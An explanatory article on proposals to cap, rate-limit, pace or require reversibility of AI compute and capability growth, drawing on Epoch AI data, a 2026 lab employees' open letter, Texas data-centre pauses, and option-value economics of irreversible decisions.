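# Limits on the growth of AI compute and capability, and requirements that it be reversible

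## What grows, and what a limit would restrict

Limits on AI growth are rules by which governments or AI companies would restrict how fast AI systems gain computing power or ability, or would allow an expansion only if someone can later undo it. Proposals range from a fixed ceiling on the computing power used for a single model to a requirement that developers wait some months before using a new model for AI research. Most proposals apply to future, more powerful systems and leave existing products alone. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if a government stopped companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful, people would still use ChatGPT as they do today.

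Discussions of limits on AI growth often conflate several quantities that grow at different speeds. "Compute" can mean the world's supply of chips or the arithmetic used to train one model, and both are different from what the model can do. A rule that limits one of these quantities may leave the others free to grow.

### Installed compute and the compute of one training run

Installed compute is the stock of AI chips in working order at a given time. Chips differ in speed, so the research organisation Epoch AI converts them into a common unit based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*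 (2026). Because owners need time to install what they buy, about 16 million of these were running then if the lag is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two.

The stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. An entry of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times. Sales are measured separately from the stock. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after rising roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. All these numbers are estimates from company accounts and press reports, and most of the uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two.

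Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to convert between the two using an older Nvidia chip, the A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The largest training run in an Epoch AI summary of findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at full speed, 100,000 A100s would take half a year to complete a run of that size.

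Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, also gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, which multiply to about five.

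The fivefold figure is less current than its date suggests, because Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had little data on closed models after early 2025. It also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so a regulator who measured only final runs would have recorded a decline. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

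Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips because developers train for longer and use a larger share of the chips. That share can still rise. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest probably serves recommender systems, customers of cloud companies and smaller developers. A cap on the world's installed compute would therefore restrict many firms that build no advanced models, and it would not immediately stop the leading developers from growing. Two companies that together held a fifth of all chips could still grow fivefold by outbidding everyone else. At OpenAI's recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, that would take around 14 months.

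It is not clear how long the present pace would last without any rule. On its trends page, Epoch AI expects the growth to continue through 2030, but it is more doubtful in its May newsletter. It argues there that once the leading developers hold most of the chips, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because a limit's effect is measured against the growth that would happen without it. If spending levels off by itself, a rate limit may restrict very little.

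### Effective compute and capability

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts give roughly equal capability. If a new training method needs half as many operations for the same result, a run of unchanged size has twice the effective compute. Rodriguez compares a limit on raw compute to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

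The growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency. With training compute growing fivefold a year, and assuming for illustration that algorithms double in efficiency each year, effective compute grows tenfold a year. If a government then froze training compute, effective compute would still double every year.

Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better indicator of risk than the raw count of operations, but much harder to measure, partly because capability can rise after the main training run. They cite estimates that further training and similar improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while the extra training usually uses about 1% of the original compute. Those estimates date from 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before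 they answer.

Capability is what a system can do, and it has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The four-point gap between the two OpenAI models equals about three and a half months of progress at the current rate.

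A single overall score doesn't show how a model's abilities differ between fields. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index but only 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A ceiling of 165 on the overall index would have blocked Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering, which is a large part of AI research.

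| Quantity | Unit | Latest growth figure | What can still grow if a rule fixes only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | H100-equivalents | 2.6 times in a year (Epoch AI, November 2026) | The leading developers' share of the chips; the efficiency of algorithms |
| Training compute | Total FLOP of one run | About 5 times a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, November 2026) | Experiments outside the final run; the efficiency of algorithms |
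| Effective compute | FLOP, adjusted for algorithms | Training compute growth times the yearly gain from algorithms | The number of copies in use, and how long each works on a problem |
| Capability | Index points | 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI, November 2026) | The number of copies in use; skills to which the index gives little weight |

### Kinds of rule

Rodriguez likens one type of AI rule to safety checks on a skyscraper under construction. The same building site can illustrate the other types.

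A cap sets a maximum level. A cap on AI compute would limit the number of operations a company may use on one model, or the number of chips it may own.

A rate limit restricts how fast AI compute or capability can grow, but not how far. Rodriguez describes a common version, in which governments set a ceiling on training compute and raise it slowly. Training compute now grows tenfold in about 17 months. A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.58, would stretch the same increase over five years. A government can also slow development by regulating how companies divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, gives the example of requiring companies to devote 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research with published results. That would leave only 5% for developing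 stronger models.

A waiting period is a required delay between one stage of growth and the next, such as a rule that the concrete of each floor of a building must harden for four weeks before work on the next floor begins. The AI Futures Project suggests one for AI research, under which companies could use a model to conduct or assist that research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

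Under a threshold tied to safety, the builders can go as fast as they like until the engineers find a crack, and then they must stop until it is repaired. For AI, the trigger is a dangerous capability, such as great skill at hacking, and the developer must prove that it can control the model before it builds a stronger one. Under a risk ceiling, independent engineers estimate the chance that the building will collapse, and construction continues while that chance stays below a set figure. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% existential risk per month for each company, where existential risk means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

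The compute thresholds now in law are milder than a limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but may still train a model of any size.

A reversibility requirement would permit an expansion of AI, such as a new data centre or the release of a new model, only if the operator could halt or undo it within a stated time and at a stated cost. AI compute and capability could still grow to any level, at any speed, as long as the expansion remained reversible on those terms.

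Each of these rules must apply to some quantity, but the easiest quantities to measure are not the important ones. The AI Futures Project defines "pacing" as control over when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a given country or worldwide. This definition is based on capability, and the underlying concern is risk. Auditors can count operations and chips far more easily than they can measure capability or risk.

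### How the question reached politics

Until 2026 such rules were mostly a matter for specialists. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, and were not asking for a slowdown now. The signatories were concerned about the automation of AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to it, and that its effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict.

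The letter's signatories drew attention because they came from competing companies. They included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

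Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly agree the pace of AI development may soon require a slowdown, but believe no lab can risk slowing down alone. A company that holds back for a month gives its rivals a month to win customers, investors and researchers. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the same month could put it much further behind. A government rule that binds every company at once removes that disadvantage, at least within one country, which gives companies a reason to ask for one.

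The letter left open which rule to adopt, and when. About a week later, the AI Futures Project answered that the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to pace development, though preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. It is harder to decide which limits, if any, would reduce the danger enough to justify their drawbacks. A limit has to delay dangerous capabilities, which delaying chip purchases may not do. People must also use the added time to lower the danger, such as through safety research or better defences. The drawbacks are that AI's benefits arrive later, officials gain power over an industry, and a rival country may carry on regardless.

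## What fast growth uses up: stocks, flows and depletable resources

Some arguments for limiting AI treat growth as using up a scarce resource, such as a metal, power grid capacity, or the time governments have to react. These arguments borrow from older debates about economic growth on a finite planet, which rely on the distinction between stocks and flows.

A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the water in a bathtub. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the litres per minute that enter from the tap or leave through the drain. The stock rises when the inflow exceeds the outflow. A resource is depletable if its stock has little or no inflow, so using it now leaves less for later.

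### How long a fixed stock lasts

Suppose that a stock of size R has no inflow and that people use r of it per year. At constant use it lasts R/r years. If use instead grows continuously at a rate g, then it reaches r × e^(gt) per year after t years, and adding up all use until time T gives

total use = (r/g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

The stock is empty when total use equals R. Solving for T gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gR/r)

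where ln is the natural logarithm. For use that doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.693.

A stock that would last 100 years at constant use lasts 6.1 years if use doubles every year (gR/r is about 69), and 3.6 years if use doubles every six months. The table also shows how long it lasts at slower growth rates, and if the stock turns out to be twice as large.

| Growth in use | Doubling time | Stock worth 100 years of constant use lasts | Stock worth 200 years of constant use lasts |
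|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 years | 200 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 43 years | 60 years |
| 1.58 times a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 18 months | 8.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 2 times a year | 12 months | 6.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 2.6 times a year (recent growth of AI compute) | 8.7 months | 4.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 4 times a year | 6 months | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |

When growth is fast, doubling the stock makes it last only about one doubling time longer, because R is inside the logarithm. If use doubled every year, a stock ten times as large would last 9.4 years instead of 6.1. Slowing the growth adds more time. If use grew 2.6-fold a year, finding a second stock of the same size would add about nine months, while slowing growth to 1.58-fold a year would make the original stock last 3.6 years longer.

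Fast growth also makes it hard to notice that a stock is running out until shortly before it does. If use doubles every year, 89% of the stock remains three years before it runs out, and about half remains one year before.

### Minerals, electricity and chips

The formula fits minerals best, because ore doesn't grow back. Data centres need copper, high-grade silicon and rare-earth metals. But nobody knows R precisely, since a higher price makes poorer ore worth mining, and recyclers can recover some metal from old servers. The growth rate in the formula is for all users combined. An industry that accounts for 1% of a metal's use today hardly affects the total, but if its use doubled every year, in less than seven years it would use as much as everyone else does now.

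Electricity is a flow. A power station that runs at full output today can do the same tomorrow, so a grid's capacity limits how many chips can run at once but is not used up. The gas that a station burns is a stock, but grid capacity usually restricts data centres long before the gas is gone. The output of chip factories is also a flow, and it limits how many chips can be added to the installed stock each year.

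Installed compute is itself a stock, with chip deliveries as its inflow and retirements as its outflow:

C(next year) = (1 − d) × C(this year) + P

Here C is installed compute, P is the compute of the chips that owners install during the year, and d is the share of the old stock that breaks down or becomes too costly to run. If d is one fifth, for illustration, and the stock grows from 100 to 260 units in a year, 20 of the original units retire and factories must deliver 180. If output stays at 180 a year, installed compute still rises to 388 a year later and 490 the year after, and it levels off near 900, where a fifth of the stock equals a year's deliveries. If deliveries stop at 260, the stock falls to about 133 in three years. Freezing chip output would therefore slow the growth of compute sharply, but compute would keep growing for years. Stopping deliveries would shrink the stock even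 if no one switched off a working chip.

Construction time limits the speed of growth. Using figures for mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between the start of a project and the release of its product. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for another ten times as large, so longer projects slow growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

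The estimate is rough. According to the same article, the added delay might be only four months per tenfold increase, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors may also pay for the next expansion before the last one has earned anything. Installed compute is still growing 2.6-fold a year, so there has been no large slowdown yet.

### Texas and the limits of a power grid

Texas has used its grid's capacity as the basis for a legal limit on data centres. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for large data centres until regulators had audited them, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Companies had requested 474 gigawatts from ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, as Kern reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*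 (2026). The grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. But much of the queue is speculative. The chair of the state's utility commission expects a lot of it never to arrive, and some developers file duplicate requests for one project.

The pause had wide gaps. ERCOT could delay only data centres that needed at least 75 megawatts, as KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) explains. Smaller sites could still connect, and so could sites in the parts of Texas that ERCOT doesn't serve. A developer could also avoid the grid by building its own power station. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and water permits for data-centre projects. This partly closed the last gap, because on-site power stations may need those permits.

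That wider pause lasted eight weeks. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that two campaign groups noticed some construction permits going through during it. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the audit was due. By then Abbott had lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium of her own. About 95% of the projects answered the audit's questions, but of more than 400 projects, only six had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

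Towns and counties have gone further. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured tighter limits in 40. The most common type was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. xAI's first Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, so a 25-megawatt cap rules out a site for training the largest models. Some places have temporarily stopped all data-centre construction. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027.

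These rules have an advantage over most proposals for limiting AI because officials can measure megawatts and voters understand an overloaded grid. But the rules only weakly limit AI itself. A developer can build elsewhere, and a megawatt powers more computation with each generation of chips. Data centres that already have permits keep running and gain value as new competitors become rarer, which helps the companies that already hold the most compute. The voters and officials were mainly concerned about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer that solved those problems would have a good claim to an exemption, regardless of what it trained there.

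### The case for limiting throughput

Ecological economists make a more general case for physical limits. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in the 1970s that production turns concentrated, useful resources into dispersed waste, and that undoing this always takes more useful energy from somewhere else. His student Herman Daly gave the name "throughput" to the flow of matter and energy from nature through the economy and back to nature as waste. Daly wanted governments to limit this flow directly. He argued that people should harvest renewable resources no faster than they regrow, emit waste no faster than nature absorbs it, and use up minerals no faster than they develop renewable substitutes.

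The best-known attempt to quantify such limits is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows and colleagues. Their computer model, World3, simulates linked stocks of people, industrial capital, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, population and industry grow exponentially, then collapse when resources become scarce.

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, added data centres to the 2004 version of World3. In their simulation, a share of industrial output goes to AI, and each unit of that output produces carbon emissions and electronic waste, at rates that decline as technology improves. Both flow into the model's stock of long-lived pollution, along with pollution from industry and farming. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged and compared the result with the standard run.

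With data centres, the pollution stock peaks later and 4% higher than in the standard run. It is 22% higher in 2060 and 45% higher in 2100. The percentage gap widens partly because pollution in the standard run is already falling by then, after industry has collapsed. Humanity's ecological footprint, a measure of land use that includes the land needed to absorb pollution, ends the century 11% higher.

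These numbers are weak evidence about AI. The researchers found more pollution because they added a source of it, and they present this as a proof of concept. They did not model AI's effects on productivity, mining or land use, any of which could matter more, and they warn that their input values could be wrong by a factor of ten. They also took the growth of data centres as given, so their results can't show whether physical limits would stop that growth.

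World3 has been controversial from the start. The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that its equations lacked a basis in data, and later that it neglected how economies respond to scarcity. Guliyeva and colleagues reply that real trends have since followed some of the model's scenarios. But in the comparison they cite, data up to 2020 fit well with both a scenario that ends in collapse and one in which technology prevents it, so the fit can't show that a collapse is coming.

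Nordhaus's second objection, the usual reply to ecological economists, is that when a metal becomes scarce its price rises, and buyers then use less of it or switch to something else. Utilities already use aluminium instead of copper for most overhead power lines. Price increases work well for materials that somebody owns and sells, but badly for pollution, because a company that pays nothing to emit carbon has no reason to emit less, however little room is left in the atmosphere.

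Efficiency is the other part of the reply, and computing is one of its best examples. The amount of computation in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures but gives reasons to doubt that the pattern will continue. Demand for services such as video streaming eventually levelled off because people have only so many hours to watch. But reasoning models give better answers the longer they compute, so developers can put every gain in efficiency into more computation, which economists call a rebound effect. The paper proposes caps on the energy available to data centres, or taxes high enough to make wasteful uses unprofitable.

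Customers will stop paying for slightly better answers when the improvement is worth less than it costs, so the claim that demand for reasoning is practically unlimited goes too far. Nobody knows when they will reach that point, but the growth in AI spending suggests it is not close.

A limit on throughput can protect a river or a power grid while AI systems keep getting stronger. An environmentalist has reason to welcome a chip that does twice the work per unit of electricity, at least if total use doesn't rebound. But under a fixed cap on a data centre's power, that chip lets the developer train with twice the compute, which matters to someone concerned about dangerous capability.

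### Stopping at one eighth

An astrophysicist and a philosopher have suggested an early limit on exponential growth in space mining. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that humanity should use no more than one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material for as long as its economy grows exponentially. This limit is less cautious than it seems, because three more doublings in the amount used would exhaust all the material.

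Their main example is iron in the asteroid belt. An eighth of it is more than a million times Earth's known iron reserves. At 3.5% growth a year, roughly the historical rate for iron, they estimate that miners would use up that eighth in about 400 years. The depletion formula gives a fairly close figure of about 420 years, starting from the 2.2 billion tonnes of ore that the world produced in 2016. The remaining seven eighths would last only another 60 years. Opening up the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune, which may hold ten times as much material, would add only a little over 60 more years.

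Elvis and Milligan chose three doublings as a compromise. Fewer would leave people too little time to rebuild an economy that depends on new material, while with more, small errors in the estimated growth rate would make the predictions unreliable and expose the planners to accusations of raising false alarms. They want people to adopt the principle long before it restricts anyone, because agreement will be harder once companies have a stake in the remaining seven eighths. They would drop it if growth stopped being exponential, or if people had a reliable way to stop growth whenever they chose.

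The reasoning about stopping distance also applies to AI. At the recent rate, three doublings of installed compute take 26 months. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, so many of those due to open in that period would already be under construction when the warning came. If growth slowed to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, three doublings would take four and a half years. The exception for a reliable brake applies too, because a developer that could quickly halt or undo an expansion would need a smaller margin. This is the idea behind a reversibility requirement.

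The one-eighth fraction cannot be applied to AI. Astronomers can estimate the mass of the asteroid belt, but nobody knows at what level of compute or capability AI becomes dangerous, so nobody can say when the world has reached an eighth of that level. Running out of iron would also stop mining from growing, whereas AI developers can continue past the dangerous level because reaching it does not exhaust a resource.

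### Whether time and control can run out

People also speak as if AI growth used up time, control and a lead over rivals. These behave differently from iron and from each other.

Response time is the interval between a warning and the danger it concerns. If a dangerous capability will appear at ten times today's compute, growth of 2.6-fold a year leaves 2.4 years, and growth of 1.58-fold leaves five. Response time depends on how much more compute the capability requires and how fast compute grows, so a government can lengthen it by slowing growth. It is scarce, but nobody can save it for later, because it passes whether or not officials act. The time a country has to answer a rival's secret advance, its response window, can likewise shrink without the country using any of it.

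A lead over rivals is more like a stock. A company that is four months ahead can spend a month on extra safety tests and still be three months ahead. Unlike a deposit of ore, the lead grows again if the company advances faster than the others. A lead can also be very small to begin with. OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index was worth less than two months of progress.

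Governments' ability to intervene consists of legal powers, competent staff, information about the industry and public support. Using this ability doesn't necessarily reduce it, just as applying safety knowledge doesn't use it up. Officials knew more about data centres after the Texas audit than before it. But the ability can decline even when it isn't used, as AI companies grow richer and more of the economy depends on them. Elvis and Milligan want a rule centuries early because of the same worry about vested interests.

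So "depletable" is a reasonable word for this ability only if the losses are hard to reverse, and the formula doesn't help predict them. Some of the decline is temporary, because a legislature can hire new experts and pass new laws. Other losses could come in a single step, and a regulator watching for a gradual decline would get no warning.

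## Why irreversible steps call for more caution

Someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on what they learn afterwards. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea comes from disputes over wild land. Engineers who leave a valley alone can still build a dam there next year, but if they flood it and people later discover that the valley was worth more, nobody can bring it back.

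Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, turned this asymmetry into a formal argument, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. The argument is that a planner (an imaginary official who wants the best outcome for society) should pay something to keep the valley as long as more information is coming, even if the planner cares only about average outcomes and doesn't dislike risk.

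### A two-period example

Suppose a country can expand a technology now, next period or never. Expansion yields a benefit of 10 per period, but it has a 15% chance of also causing a harm of 100 in the second period. The planner learns whether the technology is harmful just before the second period starts.

If nobody can undo the expansion, expanding now is worth

10 + 10 − 0.15 × 100 = 5

A planner who waits gives up the first 10, then expands only if the technology is safe:

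0.85 × 10 = 8.5

So it is better to wait. But if the planner can undo the expansion, she can collect the first 10 and stop in time if the news is bad. Expanding now is then worth 10 + 8.5 = 18.5, and waiting only loses her the first 10.

The result changes again if the planner can learn only by expanding. If she waits, she learns nothing, and expanding in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 on average. She would therefore never expand, so waiting is worth nothing.

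| Can the planner undo the expansion? | What reveals the harm | Value of expanding now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The passage of time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Yes | The passage of time | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| No | Only expansion | 5 | 0 |
| Yes | Only expansion | 18.5 | 0 |

In the first row, a planner who overlooks future learning wrongly expands now for 5. She values waiting at 0, because expanding in the second period without new information would lose 5 on average. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the correction as an imaginary tax on irreversible development. Here the tax is 8.5, the amount by which she undervalues waiting. With the tax, expanding now is worth −3.5 to her, so she waits. A planner who has already taken the learning into account would count it twice by subtracting the 8.5.

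Irreversible actions can still be worthwhile, as Arrow and Fisher acknowledged. With a benefit of b per period, a harm of D and a probability of harm p, expanding now is worth 2b − pD and waiting is worth (1 − p)b. Expanding now is better if

p < b / (D − b)

which is about 11% in the example. A planner who ignored learning would expand at any probability below 20%. The argument therefore changes the decision only between 11% and 20%. Below that range the planner should go ahead despite the irreversibility, and above it even a careless planner would hold back.

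Many expansions are only partly reversible. If the planner has a chance s of being stuck with a harmful technology, expanding now is worth 18.5 − 13.5s. This is better than waiting if s is below 74%, so even an unreliable way of reversing the expansion can justify expanding now. But if the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, s must be below 7%. The planner must also be able to act before the harm occurs, so a shutdown procedure that takes a month would not prevent a harm that occurs within a day.

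### When restraint is irreversible too

Restraint can also destroy options. A company that stops building a half-finished data centre may never recover the money, and its engineers may leave for other jobs. People who die while a medical advance is delayed don't benefit when it arrives.

Economists working on climate policy recognised this problem in the 1990s. A power company that spends billions on cleaner equipment can't recover the money if warming turns out to be mild. Robert Pindyck argued that this sunk cost is a reason to delay a policy, that lasting environmental damage is a reason to adopt it early, and that either can outweigh the other. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, makes the same point in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, using the example of fishing boats that have no other use.

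Charles Kolstad added in 1996 that a lasting stock of greenhouse gas justifies extra caution only if governments may later want to reduce it faster than it declines naturally. Otherwise they can correct an early mistake by emitting less. The same reasoning applies to installed compute. If a government discovers that it allowed too many chips, and normal retirement would bring the number down to the level it wants in time, it only has to restrict new deliveries. Irreversibility matters if the government needs to reduce the number faster than that and can't.

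In the two-period example, waiting beats irreversible expansion by only 3.5, a margin that already accounts for the benefit of 10 that the planner forgoes by waiting. If idle equipment and lost staff would cost more than 3.5, the planner should expand now. The planner should also expand now if there is more than a 41% chance that the opportunity will be gone by the second period, for example because a rival has taken it.

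This two-sidedness is the main problem with the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strict version forbids every course, including inaction. For example, banning a new drug protects patients from its side effects but may let others die of the disease, so a strict version would forbid both banning the drug and approving it.

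Sunstein (2008) also questions the word "irreversible" in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointing out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in only one direction. A company that loses a year of sales cannot get that year back, but it can usually still choose what to do next. Option value is more useful than the word "irreversible" alone because it concerns the choices that remain.

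The option-value argument still holds despite Sunstein's objection because it weighs the downsides of both courses of action. Sunstein himself accepts that people should give something up to stay flexible when a harm may be catastrophic. But the argument requires estimates of the harm, its probability and the speed of learning, and the two sides in the AI debate disagree most about these.

### Learning by waiting

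*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic model supporting slow adoption of AI. In the model, many sectors use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of these sectors can't switch back.

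People learn about the disaster only through the passage of time. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss from being stuck includes all future damage, discounted to the present. As μ falls, more sectors should switch, starting with those that have the least potential for damage.

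In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, it should take about 40 years to spread to every sector. If no disaster has happened by then, the probability of one has fallen to about 3%.

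If the new technology improves faster, by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman call this paradoxical and give two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, most of the benefits are far off, so a short delay sacrifices little. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

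The paradox also depends on stuck sectors staying stuck forever. With a 4% discount rate and 3.8% growth, permanent damage is equivalent to 500 years of damage at today's level, compared with 71 years at 2.6% growth. If a stuck sector instead escapes after 20 years on average, and nothing else changes, the formula gives full adoption after about 24 years at the slower growth rate and about 15 years at the faster one. So faster progress calls for more delay if the damage is permanent, as with human extinction, but not necessarily if society can recover in a decade or two.

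Even when the damage would be permanent, a planner wouldn't necessarily want gradual growth. In the model, each sector adopts AI all at once, and overall adoption is gradual only because the sectors differ in how much damage they risk. If all sectors were alike, the best policy would be a complete ban for some years, followed by complete adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Officials could correct this by taxing each sector if they knew enough about the damage in each. Otherwise, they could keep the most dangerous sectors closed until the technology had been used safely for longer, and let the others adopt it freely. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the key quantities are extremely uncertain, and that faster adoption may be best if other rules can prevent misuse.

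### Learning by using

In that model, people learn as much about a technology in a year without adopting it as in a year of using it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning". It works for a drug whose side effects researchers can find in a clinical trial. It works less well for AI in schools, where the harm may depend on how students and teachers change their behaviour over several years.

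*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. If it is harmful, the chance that they discover this in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

If people can easily abandon a technology, the chance to learn by using it is a reason to adopt it faster. Suppose full adoption yields benefits of 10 per period, but also causes damage of 100 per period if the technology is harmful. Without learning, a planner should refuse it if the probability of harm is above 10%. With learning by using, and with future benefits counted almost fully, she should adopt it everywhere at probabilities up to about 18%. She accepts the risk of a loss in the first period because she can stop if the technology proves harmful and enjoy the benefits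 in the next period if it doesn't.

If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on what the planner would have done without it. An optimist who would have adopted the technology everywhere should adopt it less widely, in case bad news arrives. A pessimist who would have refused it may want to adopt some of it, because otherwise she will never find out whether she was wrong. Gans therefore rejects a general presumption in favour of delay.

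A small trial may avoid the dilemma, but its value depends on how much it reveals. In the first example, expansion is irreversible and causes harm only in the second period. If the planner expands to a tenth of full size, and even this small trial always exposes a harmful technology, the trial is worth 8.15, almost as much as waiting for free information. She gains 1 in the first period and 8.5 on average from expanding fully if the technology is safe, and loses 1.35 on average from being unable to reverse the trial if the technology is harmful.

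Suppose instead that the chance of discovering the harm is proportional to the size of the trial, as in Gans's model. A trial at one tenth of full size would expose a harmful technology only one time in ten. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls only from 15% to 13.7%, and the planner needs it below 10% to expand further, so the trial is worth only 0.5. The best first step is to expand to 87% of full size, which is worth 5.2, barely more than expanding completely.

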